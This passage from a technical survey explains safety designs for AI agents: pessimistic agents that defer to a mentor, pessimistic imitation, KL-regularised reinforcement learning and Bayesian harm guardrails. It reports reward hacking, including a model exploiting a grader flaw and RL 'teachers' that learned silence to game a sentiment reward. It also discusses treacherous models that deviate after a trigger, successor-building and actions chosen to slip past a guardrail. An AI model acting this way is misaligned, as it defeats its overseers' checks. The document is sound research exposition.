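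A corollary states that, with the same probability, causing E is also useless to the agent as a step toward another goal, because the worst-case value after E is always 0. For example, an agent that would normally gain from getting an administrator's password sees no later benefit in it if nobody in the history has ever done so and the corresponding model is in the set.

### Nobody has to describe the event

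The construction of μ_E works for every event the class can check, including events no designer has thought of, so nobody has to write E down or recognise it when it happens. The agent also doesn't need a harm variable, because μ_E only attaches a drop in reward to E and no model in the proof represents E as harmful.

The drawback is that the proof applies equally to good events. Evidence cannot rule out a model in which rewards stop forever after the shop wins its first award, just as it cannot rule out one in which they stop after the first theft. The agent has reason to treat the two events differently only if its plausible set includes the theft model but not the award model, which depends only on their priors.

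The priors also determine how large β must be, so the designers have to give some thought to E, because they need a lower bound on the prior of μ_E. In the successor design by Ebtekar and Cohen, the prior of a model halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. Under a prior like that, an event that takes 20 bits to describe gives a c_E of about one in a million, and one that takes 100 bits, roughly a dozen characters of ordinary text, gives about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With w(μ) at 0.001 and a failure chance of 1 per cent, 1 − β would have to be about 8 × 10⁻³⁶ for the 100-bit event. Designers have the advantage of being able to estimate the length of a description without writing it, but longer descriptions require β to be closer to 1.

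Cohen and Hutter suggest a way to make the agent somewhat less pessimistic, which is to let the mentor choose all the actions for the first N steps and treat the posterior at that point as the new prior. If this raised the weight of μ from 0.001 to 0.5, the weight of μ_E in the example would rise from 0.000001 to 0.0005, and 1 − β could be 5 × 10⁻⁶, five hundred times larger than before. Mentored steps can't raise c_E, though, because no evidence distinguishes μ_E from μ until E happens. Most of the pessimism is therefore still needed when E is complicated.

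### Learning to match the mentor

An agent could satisfy the theorem by deferring to its mentor forever, so Cohen and Hutter also prove that the value of the agent's policy is, in the limit, at least as high as that of the mentor's. They also prove that the probability of deferring goes to 0.

Both rest on the fact that, with probability 1, either a model's predictions about everything that could follow from the agent's actual behaviour converge to the true model's, or its posterior goes to 0. The models that remain in the plausible set can still differ in their predictions about actions the agent does not take. For example, μ_E makes the same predictions as μ about what the agent will see as long as the agent avoids E. The agent can therefore become good at its job without losing its caution about E.

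The proof that the agent matches the mentor is by contradiction. Suppose that, infinitely often, the mentor's policy were worth clearly more than the agent's. The posteriors of the true world model and the true mentor model don't go to 0, so each time there would be at least a fixed positive chance that the agent drew that pair and deferred. It would therefore defer infinitely often and learn what following the mentor leads to. The worst-case value of the mentor's policy would then come close to its true value. But the agent always picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, so its own policy would be worth about as much as the mentor's, which contradicts the assumption. Most of the full proof deals with advantages that appear only after many deferrals in a row. Discounting makes an advantage smaller the further away it is, so a clear advantage can't be put off indefinitely.

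Deferrals then die out because, once the mentor has no real advantage over the agent's policy, only a very small margin could trigger a deferral, and small margins are rare.

### Acting within the mentor's range without copying

The safety theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor has no chance of taking in the same situation. By the theorem, the agent probably never causes this event before the mentor does, and the mentor can't cause it. Cohen and Hutter titled the corollary "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". It holds only if a program can decide, within the class's limits, whether the mentor's probability for an action is zero, which is a strong requirement when the mentor is a person. It also excludes only actions with a probability of exactly zero, so if the mentor would take an action once in a million times, the agent may take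 it every day. A similar principle for imitators appears in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024).

The agent does not become a copy of the mentor, however high β is. Cohen and Hutter say they had wondered whether it would, and found a counterexample. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between the actions "heads" and "tails". The reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails, so the mentor's policy always has a value of 0.75. In the limit, the agent's policy must have at least that value at every step.

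Alternating heads and tails is not good enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, the alternating sequence is worth only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9/1.9, or about 0.737, just before a tails, because the better reward comes a step later. The agent therefore has to choose heads more than half the time in the long run, by a fixed margin. An observer who compares a fair coin with a slightly biased one will eventually be 99 per cent sure that the agent's coin is biased.

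This is good for usefulness, since the agent has learned that heads yields more. It is less clear whether a very pessimistic agent would outperform a human at anything complicated. As an informal test for a 99% pessimistic agent, Cohen and Hutter ask how often people miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have seen. They answer, hesitantly, "very often". The same test at 99.999999% is much harder to pass, and Cohen concedes that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe may not be useful.

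### Once there is a precedent

The protection holds only if E has never happened. Once E happens, the rewards that follow are above zero. μ_E predicted zeros, so its posterior drops to 0. For example, if the mentor sends one misleading message to a customer, the theorem no longer limits how many more the agent sends.

The loss is not quite total, because "a misleading message for the second time" and "a misleading message to a customer under eighteen" are also events. If they are in the class, the theorem covers each until it happens, with its own, usually smaller prior.

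Ebtekar and Cohen calculate how the protection weakens in their successor design, where the models allow for a very large loss of size L. Above a minimum L, the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does, and this minimum doubles with each additional bit in the event's description. For larger L, the agent can cause the nth occurrence only when n × log₂²(n + 1) exceeds the ratio of L to that minimum. If L is a thousand times the minimum, only mentors can cause the first 36 occurrences, and the agent may cause the 37th. The protection weakens gradually instead of suddenly, but a prohibition should still hold after the 36th violation.

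### Handing over too late

The theorem permits the mentor to cause E, even if the agent's earlier actions have left the mentor no way to avoid it. Suppose the shop's agent promises delivery dates to customers, and E is a broken promise. Making a promise earns a little reward and doesn't itself cause E. One morning fifteen parcels are due and only ten items are in stock, so at least one promise will be broken whatever anyone does. Every plan now has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent defers, and the mentor is the first to break a promise.

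The model μ_E makes such a course less attractive in advance, because it gives no reward after the first broken promise. But with a discount factor of 0.99, rewards from a hundred steps ahead onwards make up only about 37 per cent of the value of a steady reward, so a plan that ends in a broken promise a hundred steps from now can still have a high worst-case value.

Cohen's partial answer is that "the agent takes an action that will eventually cause E with at least a certain probability" is also an event, which happens on the day the agent promises too much. The theorem covers this event if it is in the class, but that is far from certain. A program can recognise a broken promise by comparing two dates, but it has to predict the future to recognise a promise that will be broken.

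The coin-flip example has the same problem. Let E be the moment when the observer becomes 99 per cent sure that the coin is biased. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it happens with probability 1 under the pessimistic agent. For β close to 1, the safety theorem makes it very unlikely that the agent is the first to cause E, so the mentor's own toss must almost always cause it. The agent brings the count of heads close to the threshold, and the mentor, tossing a fair coin as usual, crosses it.

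So "the mentor would never do this" is a weaker assurance than it appears, since it may hold only in situations the mentor would reach without the agent. Ebtekar and Cohen write that, for their own agent, it still needs study whether mentors can keep avoiding a bad event when they inherit the results of other policies' actions. They also point out that an agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor. For the pessimistic agent, building a successor is itself an event, so the theorem covers it if the class can check whether it has happened and β is high enough.

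In one respect, Cohen and Hutter's design requires less of the mentor than most forms of human oversight do. A supervisor who watches an AI system and intervenes has to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions while it is under way. The mentor only has to avoid such sequences when choosing actions, and an ordinary person may avoid many of them because they are too complicated to carry out by accident.

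### How long it takes

The results about matching the mentor and about rare deferrals hold in the limit, without a bound on how long either takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that they could not do better because, in a general environment, some actions lead into traps that the agent can't leave, so no agent can guarantee that its total loss compared with the best policy stays small.

Cohen and Hutter also compare the agent with the mentor afresh at every step, starting from wherever the agent is. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object to this kind of comparison with an example in which the first move leads to either permanently high or permanently low reward. An agent that makes the wrong move counts as successful from then on, because the mentor would do no better from the same place. The objection is valid for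 the performance result taken alone. The safety theorem partly answers it, because falling into a trap for the first time is an event the theorem can cover, but only if the trap is simple enough for the chosen β.

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then acts separately. They prove that the average loss per step and the rate of requests for help both go to 0, even when mistakes are irreversible and there are infinitely many states. To get this result, they assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the agent can judge how similar two states are and transfer what it has learned between them. Their bound on the total loss grows as the number of steps to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions in which states can differ. With n = 10, the bound after a million steps is on the scale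 of 530,000, so the guarantee is slow to take effect.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in general, an algorithm either keeps constantly asking the mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter's agent is consistent with this result because its prior includes the true world and the true mentor, and there is no deadline by which its deferrals must become rare.

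Ebtekar and Cohen do give a rate. Up to constants, the number of steps at which their agent falls clearly short of its best mentor grows only a little faster than the two-thirds power of the total number of steps, or around ten thousand in a million. But one of the constants grows with the square of L, and L has to be at least about a million to protect against an event with a 20-bit description. If the true model has a prior of 0.001, it takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps before the bound rules out the agent falling short at every step. The agent may do much better than this, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

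### Why nobody can run it

Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as an idealisation that is tractable only when the class of models is very simple. The algorithm in their appendix shows how intractable the general case is. It computes the posteriors precisely enough to identify the plausible set, then examines every possible future up to a horizon beyond which discounting makes the rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are eight possibilities at each step and more than 10⁴¹⁴ futures.

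The algorithm is also more cautious than the definition because it picks the worst model afresh at every future step, which in effect treats the plausible set as rectangular. In the example of two buttons, exactly one of which works, it would allow for a future in which each button fails whenever the agent presses it, so it would value every plan at 0.

To make the agent practical, Cohen imagines replacing the minimum over models with an adversary, which would search for a simple world model that fits the past well but makes the agent's plan turn out badly. The proof would no longer apply as it stands, because it needs μ_E to be in the plausible set at every step, and a search can miss it. Cohen says one of the main reasons to doubt the whole approach is that the approximations that make it usable may ruin the safety results.

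## Pessimistic imitation of a trusted person

The pessimistic agent pursues rewards and turns to its mentor when its own plans look too risky. A simpler design leaves out the rewards and copies the mentor. This imitator doesn't need a model of the environment, but it is uncertain about how the mentor will act. Cohen and colleagues therefore take the worst case over models of the mentor, whom they call the *demonstrator*.

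Pessimistic imitation is meant for situations that never restart. Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the learner could start again in an identical copy of its environment. A sales representative who emails clients can't do that, because a relationship with a client can't be reset. The imitator therefore learns while it works, with no separate training phase, and asks the demonstrator less and less often.

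### The lowest probability that any plausible model gives

A demonstrator model gives the probability of each action the demonstrator might choose, given the history so far. The imitator updates a list of these models the same way the pessimistic agent updates its mentor models, and keeps those that pass the relative cut-off α.

The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the plausible set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

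Suppose a customer asks the online shop for a refund, and two models of the shop's best employee are plausible:

| | Refund | Ask for a receipt | Refuse | Ask the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The imitator never refuses a refund on its own, because under Model 1 the employee wouldn't. It asks one time in five. If both models had given the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the employee's choice would be just as random, but the imitator would never ask, because it asks only when the models disagree.

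If Model 2 is true, the employee, when asked, chooses a refund, a request for a receipt or a refusal with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The customer then gets a refund with probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, a request for a receipt with probability 0.36 and a refusal with probability 0.04. Refusals are 80% less common than if the employee handled every case, and requests for a receipt are 20% more common. As long as the true model is in the plausible set, an action's probability is at most (1 + q) times its probability under the demonstrator, where q is the probability of asking. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability 0.

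### What the theorems guarantee

If the true demonstrator model is on the list with a prior w above zero, it stays in the plausible set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, as a true world model would.

Cohen and colleagues prove that asking fades out by bounding a sum. Take the probability of asking at each step, cube it, and add up the cubes over an endless run. The expected total is at most

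$$s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where |A| is the number of possible actions. If the probability of asking stayed above 0.1, every step would add at least 0.001 and the total would be infinite, so the probability has to fall. The imitator may still ask infinitely many questions. A probability that shrank like one over the square root of the step number would satisfy the theorem, and would produce about 2,000 questions in a million steps.

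Cohen and colleagues show that a posterior-weighted average of the top few models converges to the true model. Each model in the plausible set makes up at least a share α of such an average, so it must get close to the true model as the average does. The plausible models are then also close to one another, which leaves little probability for asking the trusted person.

The main result is about events, such as losing a client. In a short run, the factor of 1 + q per step is already reassuring. With a 0.2 chance of asking at each of ten steps, no event can become more than 1.2¹⁰, or about six, times as likely as under the demonstrator. Over thousands of steps these factors could multiply into something enormous, so the theorem has to use the fact that asking fades out. If an event within the first t steps has probability p when the demonstrator acts alone, then the probability that it happens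 under the imitator while the true model stays plausible is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,p} - \text{a much smaller term}\right)^3}$$

This requires the environment and the demonstrator to respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. A customer who gets angrier on learning that a machine wrote the reply would violate this condition.

The bound goes to 0 as p does, but very slowly, because p appears only inside a logarithm. As with the pessimistic agent, nobody has to say in advance which events are bad. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with earlier theory, which capped how bad any outcome could be. Under such a cap, a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent looks about as serious as a rise from 1 to 2 per cent. But in a world run by people, an event may be as rare as one in a billion because people take great care to prevent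 it.

### A travel agency with three difficult clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the imitator with a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients, each time choosing yes or no for four features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes, and looking good on Instagram. For each client and feature, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The twelve unknown probabilities, with three possible values each, give 531,441 demonstrator models.

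A client quits once some other set of four probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the right probabilities do. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single restaurant without one.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator ran for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It averaged about 487 questions to the demonstrator per run, and no client quit. A client needs a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, or roughly 12,300 per run, so the demonstrator handled about 4 per cent of the recommendations.

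The number of questions follows almost directly from α. A rival model that gives one feature probability 1/3 when the true probability is 2/3 loses, on average, a third of a bit of relative weight with each answer, where one bit is a factor of two. It has to lose about 46.5 bits to fall below 10⁻¹⁴, which takes about 140 answers per client, or 420 for all three. The actual number is somewhat higher because the imitator keeps asking until the slowest feature is settled.

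An improbable model can determine the probability the imitator uses. At step 1,000 of one run, for one combination of features, the plausible models assigned the second client probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44. The leading model, with nearly all of the posterior, assigned 0.22, but the imitator used 0.11 because a model with a posterior of about one in four million assigned that value.

The method did far better in the simulation than the theorems guarantee. With the agency's numbers in the formula, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow a question at every step. The bound on events falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. The event theorem establishes that a guarantee of this kind exists in environments that never restart, but not whether this agency would keep its clients. The simulation also favored the method, because the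 true demonstrator was on the list and the list was short enough to calculate with.

Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof would remove it. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bounds grow with the fourth power of 1/w, so halving the prior makes them sixteen times larger. They acknowledge that realizability will never quite hold for a real person. They think it plausible, but haven't proved, that the imitator would rarely cause an event that the best approximation on the list would rarely cause.

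### How many questions an adversary could force

Cohen announced the result online in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied with this case. Suppose there are N equally likely models, one of them right, and N decisions to make. On one decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model predicts something other than the correct action. One model disagrees with the rest every time, so the imitator can't tell which decision is dangerous and has to ask about all of them. The number of questions then grows like 1/w, where w is the prior probability of the right model. Christiano doubted that this was practical, since the prior of a detailed model of a human could be astronomically small.

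Cohen accepted the calculation but called the situation preposterous as a picture of the real world. He argued that most wrong models fail early and together, so each answer should eliminate a large fraction of them, and the number of questions should grow with the logarithm of 1/w at first. The travel agency example supports him, because Christiano's arrangement would need about half a million questions for a list of that size.

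The remaining problem is treacherous models, which predict the demonstrator perfectly until they have a reason not to. Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm for a demonstrator who never acts at random, in which the number of questions depends mainly on the total prior of the treacherous models divided by the prior of the true one. Christiano agreed that it worked in that case, but thought there was a significant chance that the ratio was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen expected the ratio to favor the true model, because a treacherous model has to predict the demonstrator and also decide when to deviate. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and run it. Neither had a way to measure the ratio, which determines whether pessimistic imitation requires too many questions to be practical.

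### Reinforcement learning on top of an imitator

Plain imitation may not need this much protection. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, including the worry about hidden treacherous goals, and reject all of them. But after a language model has learned to predict human text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, and a slightly wrong reward can push it toward behavior that nobody wanted.

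A common safeguard is to penalise the trained policy for moving away from the original model, the *base policy*. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, which is the average evidence, from watching the trained policy act, that its actions don't come from the base policy. If the trained policy always takes an action that has probability 0.01 under the base policy, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 *nats*. If the action has probability 0 under the base policy, the divergence is infinite, so the penalty seems ideal for enforcing a prohibition.

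*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, shows that this can go wrong because the base policy only approximates the trusted person. Suppose the person would never take some action, and the imitator, after limited data, gives it a probability of 1 per cent. This is an excellent prediction, but a reinforcement learner that takes the action 1 per cent of the time is at distance 0 from the imitator and at an infinite distance from the person.

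The paper's main theorem makes the gap precise for an ideal Bayesian imitator, whose list contains every computer program that could be predicting the person and whose prior halves with each extra bit of program length. Let E be an event that has never happened before. Once E happens, there is a policy that collects nearly the highest possible reward from then on, and its total divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most

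$$d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi)$$

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, U is the goal, d is a small constant, and the last term covers the number needed to say how much reward to aim for. (It is the target value v multiplied by ξ, the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far.)

The proof resembles the one that protects the pessimistic agent. For every program that predicts the person, a slightly longer one makes identical predictions until E happens and then predicts a reward-maximiser. No data from before E can distinguish the two. If the extra code takes 30 bits, the reward-maximising programs hold at least a 2⁻³⁰ share of the imitator's posterior when E happens. The policy can therefore maximise reward from then on with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats. Over a million actions, that is about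 0.00002 nats per action. A model that changes after E keeps the pessimistic agent away from E by making E look worthless, but here such a model lets the policy maximise reward once E happens.

More training data hardly helps, because it only uses up some of the simple events. The simplest event that has not yet occurred can be as simple as the step counter reaching a round number, and the paper proves that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. A policy can also imitate the person faithfully until such an event occurs, without using any of its budget.

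The paper assumes, separately from the theorem, that the high-reward behavior is harmful, and supports this with other work on how imperfect rewards go wrong when an agent pursues them hard. The problem isn't specific to the KL divergence. Under a limit on total variation distance, a common alternative, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the base policy copies the person perfectly.

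### A teacher who stopped talking

The experiment in the same paper used Mixtral, an open language model, as the base policy. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, with plain Mixtral as the student. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. An episode ended at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

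The usual fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that it ignored the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave the agent a hard budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole episode and enforced it through the network's design. They trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

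The trained teachers mostly said nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a silent teacher can fit many of these replies into one episode. The agent used much of its divergence budget in the first few turns to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations and kept the budget the same, the share of empty replies stayed about equal at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower.

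GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged untrained Mixtral the better teacher in 84.7 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 88.7 per cent with the 20-nat agents. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behavior the base policy would show about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent after a student writes things like "I didn't want to bother you", so the agents were probably further from human behavior than their budget implied.

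This confirms one part of the argument, that a reinforcement learner can take a one-time penalty to push a good imitator into a simple pattern and then stay there with little further penalty. As the researchers point out, it doesn't confirm that high-reward policies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian imitator, and a silent teacher is a mild failure.

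Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the KL penalty look weaker as a safeguard. *MONA* (2025) points out that the penalty's strength is hard to set when the overseer can't see the cheating. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses training with automatic checkers that make mistakes, shows that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but doesn't affect the direction. In a coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to exploit a flaw in its grader in 49.8 per cent of answers. A strong penalty suppressed the cheating, but largely by preventing the model from learning anything, since accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. In a case described in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already reducing the cheating, and the penalty cancelled that benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

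*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes every leading language model as regularised in this way. But according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), recent training recipes sometimes omit the penalty, including those for the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo. This removes the weak safeguard without adding a better one.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

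The proposed replacement still limits KL divergence from a base policy, but uses the pessimistic imitator as that base policy. As long as the true demonstrator model is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Lowering an action's base probability increases the KL divergence of any policy that might take it, so a policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the demonstrator.

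In the refund example, suppose Model 1 is true and the employee never refuses. An imitator that averages the two models equally gives a refusal probability 0.1, so a reinforcement learner can make a refusal certain with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the imitator. The pessimistic imitator gives a refusal probability 0, so no finite KL budget allows one. Taking the minimum also prevents programs that turn into reward-maximisers after E from adding probability to the bad behavior, as they do under an average. Even if they are in the plausible set, they can only lower the probability of other behavior.

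The paper describes the change as a move from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". With an ordinary imitator, the agent avoids only actions that the imitator confidently predicts the person would never take, whereas the new rule excludes every action that, given the evidence, the person might never take.

Pessimistic imitation has a drawback in novel situations, where plausible models disagree most. The imitator may assign every action a probability near 0, so that no policy fits the budget. The optimiser must then be allowed to choose nothing and ask a human.

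A reader commenting on a forum post about *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* raised a harder objection, that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another reader answered that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. A rule about actions excludes those steps, whereas a reward for the result allows them. Cohen and his coauthors concede much of this. They expect performance decently better than human without being catastrophic, and say they have no route to the best possible performance. Cohen and Hutter had originally preferred a reward-seeker to an imitator for the same reason, that only the reward-seeker might greatly outperform its mentor.

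### Approximations since 2025

Nobody has yet trained a large language model as a pessimistic imitator, so no experiments directly support the replacement. The obstacle is that the plausible set would have to contain every credible model of the demonstrator.

The closest tested method starts from a handful of finished models instead. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability each model assigns to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it abstains.

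With s = 1 and R = 1, this is exactly the imitator's rule. Given the two refund models, it outputs the three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0 and abstains with probability 0.2. A second round reduces the probability of abstaining to 0.04 but doubles the guaranteed limit on the risk of an unsafe answer, because that risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The limit holds for every possible definition of "unsafe", and the true model doesn't have to be on any list. Instead of realizability, the guarantee assumes that s of the models are safe, which the algorithm can't check.

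Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images with hidden messages. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary pictures and a third hid a made-up credit card number in its pictures that viewers could not see. A random choice among the sources would return a tampered picture a third of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling returned no tampered pictures. It abstained on 37 per cent of the prompts with one round and on none with four. Thirty prompts are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 12 per cent, and the tampering source was easy to catch because it gave probability 1 to its own pictures and the other sources did not.

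Long texts are much harder for the algorithm, since even harmless language models rarely give similar probabilities to the same text. If two models differed at every word as much as the refund models do, the overlap between their distributions over 100-word answers would be at most about one in 100,000, and the algorithm would almost always abstain. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better on short or tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), the algorithm abstains less often because, after the last rejection, it tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the best rejected candidates. This makes it more useful, but the simple argument that no answer can be much more probable than the safe models make it no longer holds.

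Another line of work makes the reward model pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. A language model trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one, while the penalty was still necessary with an ordinary reward model. The method needs no model of a trusted person, so it offers no guarantee that the language model will do only what such a person might do.

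## Bengio and colleagues' bound on the probability of harm

Cohen and Hutter's agent and the pessimistic imitator are complete designs for a system that acts. A company that already has a capable agent may want only a reliable way to stop it. Bengio and colleagues worked on this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, posted in 2024 and published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025.

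Bengio and colleagues start with a committee of equally informed experts, where the safe policy is to use the highest prediction of harm. But real experts differ in credibility, and the theorems concern how many of the less credible ones a guardrail can ignore without losing its guarantee.

### A veto on another agent's actions

A separate agent of any kind proposes an action. The guardrail calculates an upper bound on the probability that H = 1 if the agent takes that action, and refuses the action if the bound exceeds the veto threshold C. The agent may then propose another. The guardrail itself has no goals and does not propose actions.

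This is closer to a prohibition than planning for the worst case is, because the guardrail's decision doesn't depend on what the agent would gain. The guardrail checks answers while the agent is running, because nobody can test every possible answer to every possible question in advance, and checking whether one particular answer is safe is a much smaller problem.

The architecture comes from a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and others, including Bengio, for AI with quantitative safety guarantees. It has a world model, a specification of what is unacceptable, and a verifier that checks actions against the specification. In the bound's case, the world model is a posterior over theories, the specification is the harm variable H, and the verifier compares the bound with C.

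Every theory has to include a probability of harm. One way is for the theory to predict the action's possible outcomes, with a separate harm probability for each. If a theory gives a 10 per cent chance that a customer misreads a message, and half of all misreadings do harm, its harm probability is 0.05. Nobody has to write the prohibition as a formula, but someone has to build a process that produces evidence about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave that to future work. They suggest that a language model could supply the harm probabilities, "perhaps unreliably".

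### When observations are independent

Suppose the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as when the online shop shows the same page to randomly chosen visitors. For each proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory. It then picks the theory with the largest product and compares that theory's harm probability, not the product, with C.

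For the message "Only two left at this price", the products are 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012 for M1, 0 for M2 and 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 for M3. The guardrail picks M3, which has the largest product, and blocks the message because M3's harm probability of 0.70 is far above the threshold of 0.05.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after some number N of observations, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability gives a harm probability at least as high as the true one. With independent data, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1, so after some point no other theory has a higher posterior. Another theory's product can then match or exceed the true theory's only if its harm probability is at least as high. If the true theory has a posterior of 0.6 and a harm probability of 0.3, its product is 0.18, and a theory with a posterior of 0.2 needs a harm probability of at least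 0.9 to match it.

The theorem doesn't give the value of N, and before N the bound can be badly wrong. Suppose M3 is true, but an unlucky run of customers has pushed its posterior down to 0.01. The product of its posterior and its harm probability is then 0.007. M1 has the largest product, about 0.0125, so the guardrail uses a harm probability of 0.02 when the true one is 0.70.

How long this can last depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's posterior to a rival's by the KL divergence between their predictions. If the true rate of complaints is 2 per cent and a rival theory puts it at 3 per cent, the divergence is about 0.0019 nats per customer, so the true theory's credibility relative to its rival grows a thousandfold after about 3,600 customers.

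The theorem requires all the theories to be distinct because the relative credibility of two theories never changes if they make identical predictions about what is observed. For example, the true theory might have a posterior of 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.7, while a second theory that makes the same predictions has a posterior of 0.9 and a harm probability of 0.1. The product of posterior and harm probability is 0.07 for the true theory and 0.09 for the second, so the guardrail always uses the second theory's harm probability of 0.1. Such pairs are easy to imagine for a prohibition on creating false beliefs, which nobody can observe directly.

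### When the agent affects what it sees

An agent's observations usually aren't independent. The floor under the true theory's posterior, δ times its prior, still holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Bengio and colleagues derive two bounds from it, neither of which requires the theories to be distinct. The weaker one uses the same products as before:

$$P(H=1 \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_i \frac{P(i \mid \text{data}) \; P(H=1 \mid i)}{\delta \, P(\text{true theory})}$$

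The bound holds because the true theory's posterior is at least as large as the divisor. The term for the true theory is therefore at least the probability of harm under that theory, and the maximum over all theories is at least as large as that term.

The bound is often useless because the maximum can exceed 1, and no probability can. If M1 is the true theory and δ = 0.05, the divisor is 0.05 × 0.48 = 0.024. M3's product of 0.035 then gives a bound of 1.46. Even without M3, M1's own product gives 0.012 / 0.024 = 0.5, although the true probability is 0.02. The bound is 25 times too high because M1's posterior is 25 times its floor. Good evidence for the true theory therefore makes the bound looser, since the divisor is still set low enough to allow for unlucky evidence.

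The stronger bound drops the division and limits which theories count. The guardrail takes the highest harm probability in the plausible set defined by the relative cut-off α:

$$P(H=1 \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} P(H=1 \mid i)$$

If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions. This is because the true theory stays in the set with at least that probability, and while it does, the maximum harm probability over the set can't be lower than the true theory's.

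The bound holds "for all actions", so the 5 per cent risk applies once to the whole history rather than separately to each decision. In at least 95 per cent of possible histories, the true theory never drops out of the plausible set, and the bound covers every action the agent could propose, including those it proposes because they seem likely to get past the guardrail.

But the bound applies to one action at a time. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions, each with a harm probability of 0.1, lead to harm with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. To keep the total risk over 25 actions at 5 per cent, C would have to be about 0.002.

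### The exploding bandit

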